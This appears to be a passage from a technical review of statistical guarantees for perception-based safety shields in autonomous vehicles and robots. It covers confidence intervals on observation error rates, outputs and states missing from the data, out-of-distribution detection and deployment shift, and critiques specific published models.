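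Taking one random frame per drive is simple and keeps the exact guarantee, though it discards most of the data. The Hoeffding interval uses every frame and is valid because each drive's detection rate is an independent number between 0 and 1.

When an error never appears, a team can count drives instead of frames. The proportion of drives that contain the error at least once is never smaller than the average error rate per frame, so an upper limit on the first is also an upper limit on the second. With no errors in 500 drives, the limit is 0.74%. Treating the 4,300 frames as independent would give 0.09%.

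Many short drives are therefore better than a few long ones. A team that plans to collect 4,300 frames for a bin would learn far more by taking one frame from each of 4,300 drives, although that may be too expensive outside a simulator.

### Checking coverage with new data

A team can also test its intervals directly by building them from half of its drives and checking how often they contain the rates measured in the other half. Those rates also have sampling error, so a correct 95% interval should contain the measured rate only about 83% of the time. With the correlation of 0.5 from the braking example, that figure would fall to about 47%, and the drop would be easy to notice with dozens of bins.

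The team has to split the data by drive. If it divides the frames at random, most drives will have frames in both halves, so the two halves will share the drives' peculiarities. The intervals will then contain about 83% of the new rates however correlated the frames within a drive are, and the test will pass even when the intervals are far too narrow.

In a related check, Peper and colleagues collected 1,000 new trajectories of the waypoint agent under the original conditions and calculated, for each tile, the Bayesian probability that the true row lay inside the 95% intervals. The median over the tiles was between 0.65 and 0.78 in four repetitions. These values are not coverage rates, because the new data also leave the true row uncertain. For a single rate with equally many old and new images, a correct 95% interval would typically get about 0.84. The published values are somewhat lower,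 which could be because the intervals miss too often, because some tiles have few new images, or because the uniform prior influences rows with many outputs.

The paper uses the median because tiles with few new images gave very low and unstable values. This choice is reasonable for detecting a changed environment, which was the paper's purpose. But it hides the cases that matter for confidence in the whole table, since half the tiles could have bad intervals without changing the median much.

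### An experiment that would settle the question

Researchers could answer most of these questions with a simulator, which can produce enough images to measure the true rates almost exactly. They could record 100,000 simulated drives with a real perception network and treat the rates in this pool as the truth. They could then divide the pool into 200 datasets of 500 drives and compute a complete table of intervals from each. If λ is at least 0.95, about 190 or more of the tables should contain every true rate, and fewer than 180 would be strong evidence that the claim is false. Repeating the calculation with different allowances, and with frames or drives as the unit, would show how much each choice affects this count.

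Testing for persistent errors requires running the shield on real image sequences instead of outputs drawn from a kernel. The best measure is the share of admitted actions that are allowed in the true state, which is available from the simulator. With β = 0.95, Scarbro and Mangal's first theorem requires this share to be at least 95% on average. Comparing the overall failure rate with the certificate would be a much weaker test. In the uniform TaxiNet runs at that threshold, 66% avoided failure, while the certificate guaranteed only 35.8%, so that rate could have fallen by 30 percentage points without violating the certificate.

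## Outcomes and states missing from the model

Even after counting independent images correctly, a team must decide how its model should treat outcomes and states the dataset never showed. If a network made no mistake of a certain kind in 100 images, the true rate of that mistake may be zero or just small, and the model needs a number for it. Missing model mass is the real probability of anything to which the model gives no probability. It can arise in four ways.

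| What is missing | Example | What the images reveal |
|---|---|---|
| An output in one state | The network outputs "wet" for some clear roads, but for none of 100 blocked ones | The 95% upper limit on its rate for blocked roads is 0.036 |
| All images of one state | The model includes flooded roads, but nobody photographed one | Nothing about any output in that state |
| An output in the whole table | The perception software returns an error code that has no column | Nothing, unless someone logged the errors |
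| A state in the whole model | A bridge has collapsed, and the model has only clear, blocked and flooded roads | Nothing |

Published models can omit both outcomes and states. Peper and colleagues group the mountain car's position errors into 11 intervals between −0.5 and 0.5, but one of their sample images, with heavy noise, produces an error of 0.58. In Scarbro and Mangal's CartPole model, the bins cover cart positions from −0.318 to 0.397. The standard task lets the cart move 2.4 units from the centre in either direction, so a cart one unit from the centre is safe but belongs to no bin. Software could assign it to the nearest bin, but that bin's error rates come from carts in other positions.

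### Why a zero is worse than a small error

Suppose the road is clear with probability 0.1 before the network's next output. The network outputs "wet" for 5% of clear roads and did so for none of the 100 blocked ones. If the model treats that zero as exact, the belief that the road is clear after a "wet" output is

0.1 × 0.05 / (0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 0) = 1.

With the upper limit of 0.036 in place of the zero, the belief can be as low as

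0.1 × 0.05 / (0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.036) = 0.13.

So one model takes the output as proof that the road is clear, while the other leaves open that it is probably blocked.

Ordinary errors in the table do much less harm than a zero. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of "clear" against "blocked" by the ratio of the two emission probabilities. If the true rate on blocked roads is 0.01 and the table has 0.005, the odds are twice as high as they should be, and the belief that the road is clear is 0.53 instead of 0.36. If the table has zero, the odds are infinite, however small the true rate is.

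Later outputs can't correct the mistake either. Suppose the true rate of "wet" on blocked roads is 0.001, and the network outputs "blocked" for 15% of clear roads and about 70% of blocked ones. With the true rate in the table, the belief that the road is clear rises to 0.85 after "wet" and falls to 0.20 after two "blocked" outputs. With a zero in the table, the belief rises to 1 after "wet" and stays there, because the probability of a blocked road is now zero and multiplying it by any rate leaves it at zero. The row is off by only 0.001, so the total-variation bound on the average damage per run is small, but the shield gives no protection in the rare run where the error happens.

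The upper limit can also keep the vehicle stopped for lack of data. Even if the 5% rate on clear roads is known exactly, a shield with β = 0.9 will stop the vehicle after "wet" until the team has collected about 6,000 images of blocked roads without seeing that output.

### When no state explains the output

Zeros can also make the update impossible to compute. Suppose the belief that the road is clear has jumped to 1, and the table gives the next output a probability of zero on a clear road. Every state then has a weight of zero, and the update has to divide zero by zero.

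In their appendix, Scarbro and Mangal define the new beliefs only for kernels that give the output a positive probability. If every upper limit were zero, their linear program would have no solution, because the weights would have to add up to both zero and a positive constant. Clopper–Pearson intervals prevent this for any listed output in a state that has images, because the upper limit after a zero count is always positive. They don't help with an output that has no column, and the paper gives no rule for one.

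A programmer therefore has to choose what the shield does next. Schäfers and colleagues reset the belief to equal probabilities when the model can't account for the network's output, which is convenient for a planner but risky for a shield. In a model with 16 states, an action allowed in 15 of them would then score 0.94, and a shield with β = 0.9 would permit it just after the model had failed. Resetting the belief envelope to all possible beliefs is safer. The action's lowest score is then zero, and the shield permits only actions allowed in every state.

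### What published models do with a zero count

Peper and colleagues also use Clopper–Pearson intervals, and their definition of an interval MDP permits a lower limit of zero, but their printed algorithm calculates intervals only for the pairs of states and outputs that occur in the data. A second algorithm then finds the successors of every pair, including those that never occurred, but it doesn't give the unseen pairs intervals either. In their worked example, four images of one mountain car state produce three different outputs, so the other 8 of the 11 outputs have no interval for that state.

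The waypoint model has 576 position tiles. If the estimates use the same tiles, there are 331,776 pairs of position and estimate, and each would need at least one transition. The paper reports about 16,000 transitions in total, so the team either left out most of the pairs or grouped the estimates far more coarsely than the positions.

If the model left out the unseen pairs, it omitted a lot of probability. The noise spreads 200 estimates over many half-unit tiles, and some tiles get none. If we ignore the edges of the area, these empty tiles would hold about 6% of the probability where the variance is 0.5 and about 40% where it is 4. The omission may have done little harm to this agent, because its steps are at most 0.7 units long and estimates in neighbouring tiles lead to nearly the same movement. That could explain why the model still covered all the real trajectories. An omitted output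 would matter more in a system where it triggers an action that no other output does.

### Why model checkers want fixed transitions

Cleaveland and colleagues use a stricter definition, in which each transition has either an interval with a positive lower limit or a probability of exactly zero. They explain that this keeps the graph of possible transitions the same for every choice of probabilities, which their model-checking algorithms require.

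Some properties depend on whether a transition is possible at all, however unlikely it is. Suppose a robot is trapped in a corner and escapes with probability p at each step. If p is one in a million, the robot eventually escapes with probability 1, but if p is zero, it never escapes. The lowest probability of eventual escape is therefore 0 if the interval for p starts at zero, and 1 if it starts at one in a million. Model checkers usually begin by searching the graph for states that can never reach the goal and states that are certain to reach it. That search has a single answer only if the graph is fixed.

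The strict definition rules out the interval that Clopper–Pearson gives after a zero count, which runs from 0 to a positive limit. The enlargement for variation inside a bin can cause the same problem without any zero counts. Cleaveland and colleagues' synthetic detector finds an obstacle at distance d with probability

1 / (1 + e^(0.1(d − 35))).

Between 30 and 50 metres, this probability falls from 0.62 to 0.18, with an average of 0.39. If a team treats that stretch as one bin, the enlargement is 0.44. The lower limit is then below zero even with unlimited data, so the team has to replace it with a value the definition accepts.

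Removing the transition would be unsound, because the detector does find the obstacle there. Raising the lower limit to a tiny positive number, such as one in a million, is usually harmless for a run of fixed length. Over 20 steps, the trapped robot's escape probability rises from 0 to 0.00002. The change is also usually harmless in the braking model, because the car always stops or crashes within a limited number of steps. For a property with no time limit, the tiny number can be badly misleading, because a checker could certify that the robot is sure to escape when the only evidence for the escape route is a number that an engineer entered to satisfy the definition.

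### Estimating the probability of what nobody saw

Clopper–Pearson intervals limit each unseen output separately. A team may also want to know the total probability of all the unseen outputs in a state. I. J. Good published an estimate of this in *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters* (1953) and credited the idea to Alan Turing. If N₁ is the number of outputs that appear exactly once in n images, the estimate is

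total probability of the unseen outputs ≈ N₁/n.

This works because each image in the dataset can stand in for a further one. If we set an image aside, its output is new to the remaining images exactly when that output appears only once in the whole dataset. This is true of N₁ of the n images, so N₁/n estimates how often a further image would produce a new output. On average, the estimate is too high by at most 1/n.

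Suppose a network names the type of obstacle on the road, and 9 of its labels appear exactly once in 1,000 independent images. The estimate is then 0.9%.

A safety proof needs an upper limit as well as an estimate. McAllester and Ortiz (2003), in *Concentration Inequalities for the Missing Mass and for Histogram Rule Error*, bound how far the unseen probability can rise above its average. Combining their result with a standard bound on how far N₁/n can fall below its own average gives, with confidence 1 − δ,

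unseen probability ≤ N₁/n + (1 + √2) · √(ln(2/δ)/n).

At 95% confidence and with 1,000 images, the second term is 0.147, so an estimate of 0.9% gives a limit of 15.6%. With 100,000 images, the same estimate gives a limit of 2.4%.

A simpler argument gives a tighter limit than Good–Turing when the list of outputs is short. If a group of outputs has a total probability of at least ε, the probability that n images all miss it is at most (1 − ε)^n. A list of m outputs has 2^m possible groups, so the probability of missing at least one group that large is at most 2^m · (1 − ε)^n. Setting this bound to 0.05 gives a limit of 3.0% for 40 labels and 1,000 images. In this example, the Good–Turing limit is tighter only for lists of more than about 240 outputs, but it also works when the list has no fixed length, as with a system that describes the scene in words.

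Peper and colleagues give an example of how far the methods can disagree. For one mountain car state, 28 new images produce four of the 11 outputs, which appear 3, 7, 11 and 7 times. The other seven outputs never appear.

| Method | Total probability of the seven unseen outputs |
|---|---|
| Zeros taken as exact | 0 |
| Good–Turing estimate | 0 |
| Uniform prior, average | 0.18 |
| 95% limit from counting groups | 0.32 |
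| 95% Good–Turing limit | 0.88 |

The Good–Turing estimate is zero because no output appeared exactly once. With only 28 images, this is weak evidence that the unseen outputs are rare. The 0.18 comes entirely from the prior.

All these methods assume independent images. Good–Turing is especially sensitive to consecutive video frames, because an output that occurs in one frame will probably occur in the next. Few outputs then appear exactly once, so the estimate is too low. Taking one random frame from each drive avoids this.

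The same formula can estimate how often new situations occur. Suppose a team classifies 1,000 independent journeys by weather, road surface and type of obstruction, and 30 combinations appear exactly once. About 3% of further journeys should then bring a new combination. This figure depends on how finely the team classifies the journeys, since with enough detail every journey is unique. It also applies only to journeys chosen in the same way. An estimate based only on summer journeys doesn't account for icy roads, and a larger summer dataset or a better formula wouldn't fix that. The estimate also doesn't help determine which actions would be safe in a new situation.

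### A state without images

For a state that the model lists but the dataset lacks, the honest interval for every output is 0 to 1. Scarbro and Mangal don't discuss this case, but their conventions for limits of exactly 0 and 1 both apply when there are no images, which gives the same answer. (Their separate formula for the upper limit after a zero count doesn't work here, because it would need a beta distribution with a parameter of zero.)

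These intervals can rule out many actions, even if the unsampled state is unlikely. Suppose a road is clear with probability 0.98 and flooded with probability 0.02, and driving on is safe only if it is clear. The network outputs "clear" for 80% of clear roads. It has not been tested on flooded roads, so it might output "clear" for all of them. Each "clear" output then has to count as possible evidence of a flood.

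| "Clear" outputs in a row | Lowest belief that the road is clear |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.980 |
| 4 | 0.953 |
| 5 | 0.941 |
| 10 | 0.840 |
| 20 | 0.361 |

A shield with β = 0.95 lets the vehicle drive on after four "clear" outputs and stops it after the fifth, although the network has reported nothing unusual.

A small amount of data would remove most of this problem. If the team photographs ten flooded roads and the network never outputs "clear", the upper limit falls from 1 to 0.31. That is below 0.8, so each "clear" output now lowers the belief in a flood, and the shield lets the vehicle continue. Deliberately collecting images of unsampled states is therefore the best remedy where possible, although some states are too dangerous to stage with a real aircraft.

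Bins with equal numbers of images can hide a gap in the data. If one bin spans the gap, every state in the model appears to have been sampled, but the rates inside the gap come from images taken outside it.

### An "other" output

A team can add a column called "other" for outputs that have no column of their own, and map every error code, missing value and out-of-range estimate to it. The update then always has an entry to use. If "other" never appears in the images of a state, its interval for that state runs from zero to the usual upper limit.

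The shield becomes very cautious when such an output arrives. If the lower limit on the output's probability is zero in every state, the worst kernel can give it a nonzero probability in only the most harmful state that is still possible. An action's lowest score is then zero unless every state that is still possible allows the action. In the road example, the vehicle has to stop.

How often this happens depends on how often the network outputs "other". If "other" appears once in 1,000 pictures, independently, it will interrupt about 2% of 20-step runs. At one in 100, it will interrupt about 18%. But an output that common will also appear in the test images, so the team can estimate how often each state produces it, with confidence intervals. The shield can use those intervals like any others, so it may no longer have to stop.

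A team can also group rare labels as "other" before it collects any data, so that the whole group needs only one interval per state. If none of those labels appears in 1,000 images, the 95% upper limit on their total probability is 0.37%, compared with the 3.0% from counting all the groups of 40 labels. The 0.37% would be invalid if the team chose the labels after seeing which ones had zero counts. The controller can't distinguish between labels in the group, so labels that call for different actions should stay separate.

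### Detecting unfamiliar images

An "other" column doesn't help if a collapsed bridge makes the network output an ordinary "clear". The belief must still sum to 1 over the listed states, so repeated "clear" outputs can push the probability of a clear road close to 1. If a fraction q of journeys contain a situation that the model lacks, and the certified safety probability for the rest is p, the overall guarantee is only (1 − q) · p. With p = 0.99 and q = 0.02, that is about 0.97.

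An out-of-distribution detector, which flags images that differ from the training data, might catch some of these situations. Cleaveland and colleagues note that such monitors don't guarantee correct predictions on whole sets of inputs. If a detector catches 90% of the foggy images in a test set, its detection rate for collapsed bridges is still unknown. Using 0.9 to reduce q would require assuming that the unknown situations are as easy to detect as the tested ones.

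False alarms are the main drawback. If the vehicle stops at every alarm and each ordinary picture independently has a 5% chance of causing one, about 64% of 20-step runs will be interrupted. At the TaxiNet guard's rejection rate of about 18%, the figure would be 98%.

A team could reduce the number of stops by treating the alarm as one more output and measuring its rate in each state. Suppose 50 of 1,000 images cause an alarm when the road is clear, and 50 of 1,000 when it is blocked. Both intervals are about 0.037 to 0.065, so one alarm can lower a belief of 0.95 that the road is clear to 0.92, and a shield with β = 0.9 would let the vehicle continue. But those rates come only from clear and blocked roads. If a collapsed bridge caused the alarm, the shield would treat it as weak evidence about two states, neither of which is the true one. Of these two responses, only stopping at the alarm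 protects against a missing state, but it also means stopping for every false alarm.

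## When deployment differs from the data

Confidence intervals describe the network under the conditions in which the team took its test images. Scarbro and Mangal distinguish two ways operation can differ. A policy shift changes which states the system visits, for example because a new controller keeps the aircraft closer to the centre line. A deployment shift changes the emission probabilities, for example because the light is worse. Scarbro and Mangal argue that a table with intervals is unaffected by policy shift and helps against deployment shift. The first claim is right with one important exception, and the second depends on what counts as a shift.

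### How a new controller can change the rates

A new controller can change how often the system visits a state without changing that state's row of the observation kernel, but only if the mix of situations within the state stays the same.

Suppose an aircraft can reach the runway by a sunny taxiway or by one in the shade of some hangars, and the model records only position and heading. Assume that the network estimates heading correctly on 91.25% of sunny pictures and 53.87% of shaded ones, the rates that Watson and colleagues measured for bright and dark images. If 90% of the test images come from the sunny taxiway, the measured accuracy will be about

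0.9 × 0.9125 + 0.1 × 0.5387 = 0.875.

With 2,000 images, the 95% interval is about 0.86–0.89. A new route planner then sends the aircraft along each taxiway half the time, and the accuracy falls to 0.726. The emission probability is now far outside its interval because the policy changed, even though the network, the camera and the light on each taxiway are the same as before.

The change equals the shift in the mix multiplied by the difference between the two rates, here 0.4 × 0.374 = 0.15. A policy shift is therefore harmless if the network performs equally well in all the situations that a state groups together. If it doesn't, the team can give sunny and shaded taxiways separate rows. For a variable that the bins already divide, such as distance, the team can also enlarge the interval as Cleaveland and colleagues do, because an interval that contains the rate at every distance in a bin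 contains the rate for any mix of those distances.

Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming*, derive a similar bound for a car that predicts how pedestrians will move. They divide the possible situations into regions and assume that the distribution of prediction errors changes by at most L per unit of distance within a region. A new policy can then change a region's error distribution, in total variation, by at most L times the region's diameter. If L is 0.01 per metre and the region is 2 metres across, the change is at most 0.02. The assumption is reasonable for gradual changes, but it would fail at the edge of a hangar's shadow, where accuracy can drop sharply within a metre.

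### More data gives less protection

The width of a confidence interval depends on the size of the dataset, not on how much conditions will change. Suppose the network makes a certain mistake on 10% of the test images. The table shows whether the 95% interval would still contain the true rate if that rate rose to 11% or 15% in operation.

| Test images of the state | 95% interval | Contains 11%? | Contains 15%? |
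|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.049–0.176 | yes | yes |
| 1,000 | 0.082–0.120 | yes | no |
| 10,000 | 0.094–0.106 | no | no |

The team with 100 images is protected against both changes only because it knows so little about the original rate, and a different sample of 100 images might not have protected it. If the true test rate is 10%, about 79% of datasets with 100 images give an interval that contains 15%, compared with fewer than 1% of datasets with 1,000 images.

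Changes in lighting can shift the observation probabilities by much more than the width of the intervals. The TaxiNet test set has 7,035 images of an aircraft pointing straight ahead, and the network is right on 67.5% of them. The interval around that figure extends only about 2 percentage points either way, even when it is widened so that all 256 intervals in a table hold together with 95% confidence. The gap between bright and dark images in the study by Watson and colleagues was 37 points.

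Scarbro and Mangal include sampling error in deployment shift, since rates measured on a finite dataset never exactly match the rates in operation, and their intervals do protect against that part. They describe their aim as guarding against deployment shift "to the extent that is feasible", and their guarantee applies only if the true rates lie in the intervals. However, they also write that the intervals make the model robust to deployment shift, which a reader could easily take to include new weather or a new airport. Their experiments provide no evidence of robustness to such changes, because every simulated kernel, including the adversarial ones, came from inside the intervals.

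### Checking an old model in a new environment

Peper and colleagues propose a test of whether an existing model still applies. The team collects labelled data in the new environment. For each state, it then draws random rows from the Dirichlet distribution described earlier and records the fraction that lie inside the old intervals. This fraction, the state's score, estimates the probability that the new rates still fit the old model.

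For a state with two outputs, the calculation doesn't require random draws. Suppose 100 mistakes in 1,000 images gave the old interval of 0.082–0.120 for the probability of a mistake.

| Mistakes in the new data | Probability that the new rate is in the old interval |
|---|---|
| 100 of 1,000 | 0.96 |
| 110 of 1,000 | 0.83 |
| 150 of 1,000 | 0.002 |
| 1 of 10 | 0.16 |

The third row is a clear sign that the rate has changed. The last row is ambiguous, because ten images leave the new rate so uncertain that the score would be low even if the rate had not changed.

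Peper and colleagues tested the method on their simulated waypoint agent by adding a constant bias to its estimates of the waypoint's position. They collected 1,000 runs in each environment and used the median score over the tiles as the overall result. The median was 0.65–0.78 without a bias and 0.0000 in all ten environments with biases from 2.45 to 3.00 units, so any threshold between 0 and 0.65 would have separated the two groups.

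This was an easy test because the target has a radius of 2 units, so every bias was large enough to move the apparent waypoint outside it. The agent's success rate was 50.5% at the smallest bias and 2.5% at the largest, compared with 100% without one. Peper and colleagues counted an environment as shifted only if the 99% interval for its success rate lay entirely outside the model's predicted range of 0.584–1. They left out biases between 0 and 2.45 because they couldn't label them conclusively. The results therefore don't show how the score behaves for moderate shifts, which a team is more likely to overlook. A small bias might also lower the score to zero without making the agent less safe, because the score measures only whether the rates have changed.

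The threshold may not transfer to other models either. In the test of different tile sizes, the median scores were 0.464, 0.450, 0.314 and 0.406. The paper doesn't state which environment these scores came from. If they came from the unchanged environment, the paper's example threshold of 0.5 would have raised a false alarm for all four models.

The team didn't test the mountain car, the only one of the two systems with a vision network, in a shifted environment. They showed that noisier images produce larger position errors, but calculated the score only at the original noise level.

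### The theorem and the median

The validation comes with a theorem that if the new system's rates all lie inside the old intervals with probability 1 − γ, then the old safety bound holds for the new system with the same confidence. In this paper γ is a probability of error, not the one-step safety level of a shield. The theorem's printed conclusion refers to the old system, but the proof is about the new one. The confidence is a Bayesian probability that depends on the uniform prior, although the theorem is written as a probability over random datasets.

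The theorem requires the probability that all the rows fit at once. The lowest score of any tile, which Peper and colleagues describe as a conservative choice, is still too optimistic, because the probability that every row fits can't be higher than the probability that the worst one does. The method treats the tiles as independent, so their probabilities multiply. If each of 576 tiles scored 0.99, the lowest score would be 0.99, but the probability that every row fits would be 0.3%.

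The median is even further from what the theorem requires. The median score of 576 tiles can be 0.78 even if 287 of them score zero. Those could be the tiles next to the barriers, where a wrong estimate causes a collision. The algorithm also scores only the tiles that appear in the new data, so it provides no evidence about places the new runs didn't reach.

The median is a sensible choice for an alarm, but it isn't the confidence that the theorem refers to. A valid lower limit on that confidence is one minus the sum of the amounts by which each tile's confidence falls short of 1. To get 95% confidence with 576 tiles, the average shortfall has to be below 0.0001, which would take wider intervals, much more new data or both. The paper suggests concentrating on the states that matter most to the safety calculation, which would make this easier.

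A team with that much labelled data from the new environment could also use it to build new intervals and check the system again. Validation is therefore most useful as a quick warning, when the team has enough data to detect a large change but not enough to build a new table of intervals.

### Widening the intervals by a stated amount

A team can also prepare for change by choosing a shift budget, a limit on how far each row may move between the test and operation. If each row moves by at most δ in total variation distance, no single rate can change by more than δ. Subtracting δ from each lower limit and adding it to each upper limit therefore gives a set that contains the new kernel with the original confidence λ. With 10,000 images and δ = 0.05, the interval 0.094–0.106 becomes 0.044–0.156, which contains 15%. Collecting more images narrows the interval, but its width never falls below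 0.10.

Scarbro and Mangal's shield could use these intervals without being modified, since its calculation doesn't depend on where the limits come from. However, it would block more actions. In the two-state example, a budget of 0.05 lowers the worst belief after one output from 0.538 to 0.491, so a shield with β = 0.5 would now stop the vehicle.

The same budget is very crude for rare errors. If a mistake never appears in 10,000 images, the upper limit on its probability is 0.00037, and adding 0.05 makes that limit more than 100 times as large. Restricting the factor by which an error rate can grow is more practical for these errors. Assuming that no error rate more than triples would raise the limit to only 0.0011.

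Several recent papers apply budgets to conformal prediction. *When Environments Shift* (2026) gives corrections for different measures of distance. For total variation, the correction subtracts the size of the shift from the coverage, so a cutoff that covers 98% of cases before a shift of 0.03 covers at least 95% afterwards. Wang and colleagues use the same rule within each of their regions. For the sets of headings discussed earlier, a 98% cutoff requires at least 49 calibration images, compared with 19 for a 95% cutoff. If the budget is 0.05 or more, no cutoff below 100% guarantees 95% coverage.

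*Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) describes a monitor that enlarges its predictions in this way and triggers a safety override if the worst predicted path would break a requirement. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) sets the budget for whole trajectories instead of single steps. The difference matters when choosing the budget, because a shift of 0.01 at each step can compound to 0.18 over 20 steps.

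All these guarantees depend on the budget being large enough, and test images from a single environment can't show whether it is. Data from a second environment help, but they don't necessarily reveal what caused the change. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) models a shift as an intervention on one conditional distribution and points out that different interventions can produce the same new distribution. For example, a dirty lens and evening light might raise the same error rate by the same amount, but only the dirty lens would still raise it at noon.

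### Adjusting while the system runs

Some methods respond to a shift instead of setting a limit in advance. *From Uncertain to Safe* (2025) lists conformal methods for three kinds of change, including covariate shift and label shift. In covariate shift, some inputs become more common, and weighted conformal prediction gives more weight to calibration images that resemble the new conditions. In label shift, the mix of true states changes but each state produces the same images, and a related method estimates the weights from unlabelled data. Policy shift is label shift if the mix within each state stays the same. For example, if 10% of the calibration images show the edge of the taxiway and a new controller spends 40% of its time there, each edge image gets a weight of 4 and each other image a weight of 2/3.

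Neither method can correct for conditions missing from the calibration data. If the team has no images taken in fog, for example, it cannot give such images more weight.

The third method, adaptive conformal inference, handles unknown shifts that vary over time. After every miss it makes the next prediction set larger, and after every success slightly smaller. In the long run, the share of misses approaches the chosen level without any assumption about the shift. But misses can come close together. With a target of 5% and a typical small step size of 0.005, the method could miss 11 times in a row before its sets included every state. Wang and colleagues object to an earlier motion planner of this kind because it reacts only after errors occur, which is too late if conditions change suddenly. The method also needs the true state soon after each prediction.

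Change detection has a similar delay. A standard detector adds up evidence that an error rate has risen and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. Cleaveland and colleagues cite a version by Zhao, Calinescu and others for models checked during operation. The table gives the approximate delay for each change, using a detector designed for that change and set to average one false alarm per 10,000 labelled images.

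| Change in the error rate | Labelled images before the alarm |
|---|---|
| 10% to 40% | 20 |
| 10% to 15% | 300 |
| 0.01% to 0.1% | 1,000 |

At one image per second, 300 images take five minutes if every image gets a label. In the last case, the detector raises an alarm at every error, because the original rate already produces one error per 10,000 images. The alarm comes only after the system has made a dangerous error. A detector without labels can only track how often each output appears. Those frequencies also change when the aircraft spends more time in a different part of the taxiway, so the detector could mistake a harmless policy shift for a deployment shift.

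### Using whole environments as the data

*Perceive With Confidence* (Dixit, Mei and colleagues, 2024) gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on the policy. A four-legged robot crosses a room full of chairs, and a pretrained network draws boxes around the chairs it detects. The team simulated 400 rooms and tested the network from the same 2,000 sampled robot configurations in each. A room's score is the smallest margin that, when added to the boxes, makes them cover every visible chair from all 2,000 configurations. The robot then adds a margin of 0.75 metres, which is large enough for at least 85% of new rooms.

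The margin covers the worst position in each room, so it doesn't matter which of the sampled positions the robot visits. The baseline averaged the errors over positions, which gave a margin of only 0.05 metres. In simulation, the baseline misclassified part of an obstacle as free space in 54% of rooms, above the permitted 15%, while the new method did so in none. When the team changed one weight in the route planner, the baseline's rate rose to 64% and the new method's to 2%.

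The increase for the baseline could be due to chance if the team used 100 rooms per setting, as in its main experiment. Dixit and colleagues also write that the larger shift led to more collisions for the baseline, but their table shows collisions falling from 14% to 2%. The clearest evidence for the new method is therefore the large gap between the two methods at both settings.

The team also tested a real robot in 30 arrangements of chairs not used in training or calibration. With the new method, the robot was safe in 27 of the 30 trials (90%), while the baseline hit a chair in half of them. The 90% rate is consistent with the guaranteed 85%, although its 95% confidence interval is wide, at about 73–98%. The real room was a deployment shift because the calibration rooms were simulated. The proof covers only new rooms from the same source as the calibration rooms, so the hardware result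 is encouraging evidence about a case the proof doesn't cover.

The same idea could provide a shift budget for an observation kernel. Suppose a team builds a reference table from one airport, then measures the error rates at 19 others, using enough images to make sampling error negligible. For each of the 19, it finds the smallest δ that widens the reference intervals enough to contain all of that airport's rates. If the team chooses these 19 airports and a twentieth at random from those where the aircraft will operate, the probability that the twentieth needs a larger δ than all the others is at most 5%. The strength of this guarantee depends on the number of airports, so more images from the first airport would not improve it.

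### Attackers who choose the picture

An emission probability is an average over the images that a state normally produces, but an attacker can choose the image. If a painted pattern makes the network output "clear" for a blocked road, the attacker can use it every time, and the error rate on that road becomes 1. A team that saw no mistakes in 10,000 ordinary images would have an upper confidence limit of 0.037% on the error rate, but that limit doesn't show whether such a pattern exists.

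A shift budget gives little protection here. Even if attacks affect only one journey in 1,000, the attacker can wait until the vehicle is in front of an obstacle and then fool the network at every step.

The team needs a bound that holds even for the worst image the attacker could produce, so it first has to define the permitted changes, such as a patch of a certain size or a limited change in brightness. A verifier then tries to prove, for each test image, that none of these changes would make the network output "clear". If it fails to prove this for 80 of 1,000 images of blocked roads, the 95% upper limit on the share of vulnerable images is about 9.9%, and the shield would use this limit in place of the ordinary error rate.

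This limit holds only for the listed changes and for roads that the attacker can't choose. An attacker who can pick the location will pick one where the network is vulnerable, so the team would need a proof for every location. The rates then no longer help, and the safety argument must rest on a hard bound on the possible outputs, like the one in a perception contract.

### Data that would settle the dispute

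Researchers could measure how much protection the intervals give by testing one network in many environments. They would need labelled images from perhaps 60 combinations of airport, season and camera, with the aircraft's true position recorded by an independent instrument. Each combination should have thousands of images of the same states, including those near the edge. The researchers would build intervals from one environment and check how often those intervals contain the rates in the others, first with 100 images per state, then with 1,000 and 10,000.

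If the rates barely vary between environments, the intervals should contain about 95% or more of the new rates at every sample size. If the rates do vary, this share should fall as the number of images grows. For an error rate that averages 10% and varies between environments with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, the share would be about 78% with 100 images, 34% with 1,000 and 11% with 10,000. In this example, sampling error and the variation between environments are equally large at 100 images. With more images than that, a team would learn more by visiting another airport than by taking more pictures at the first one.
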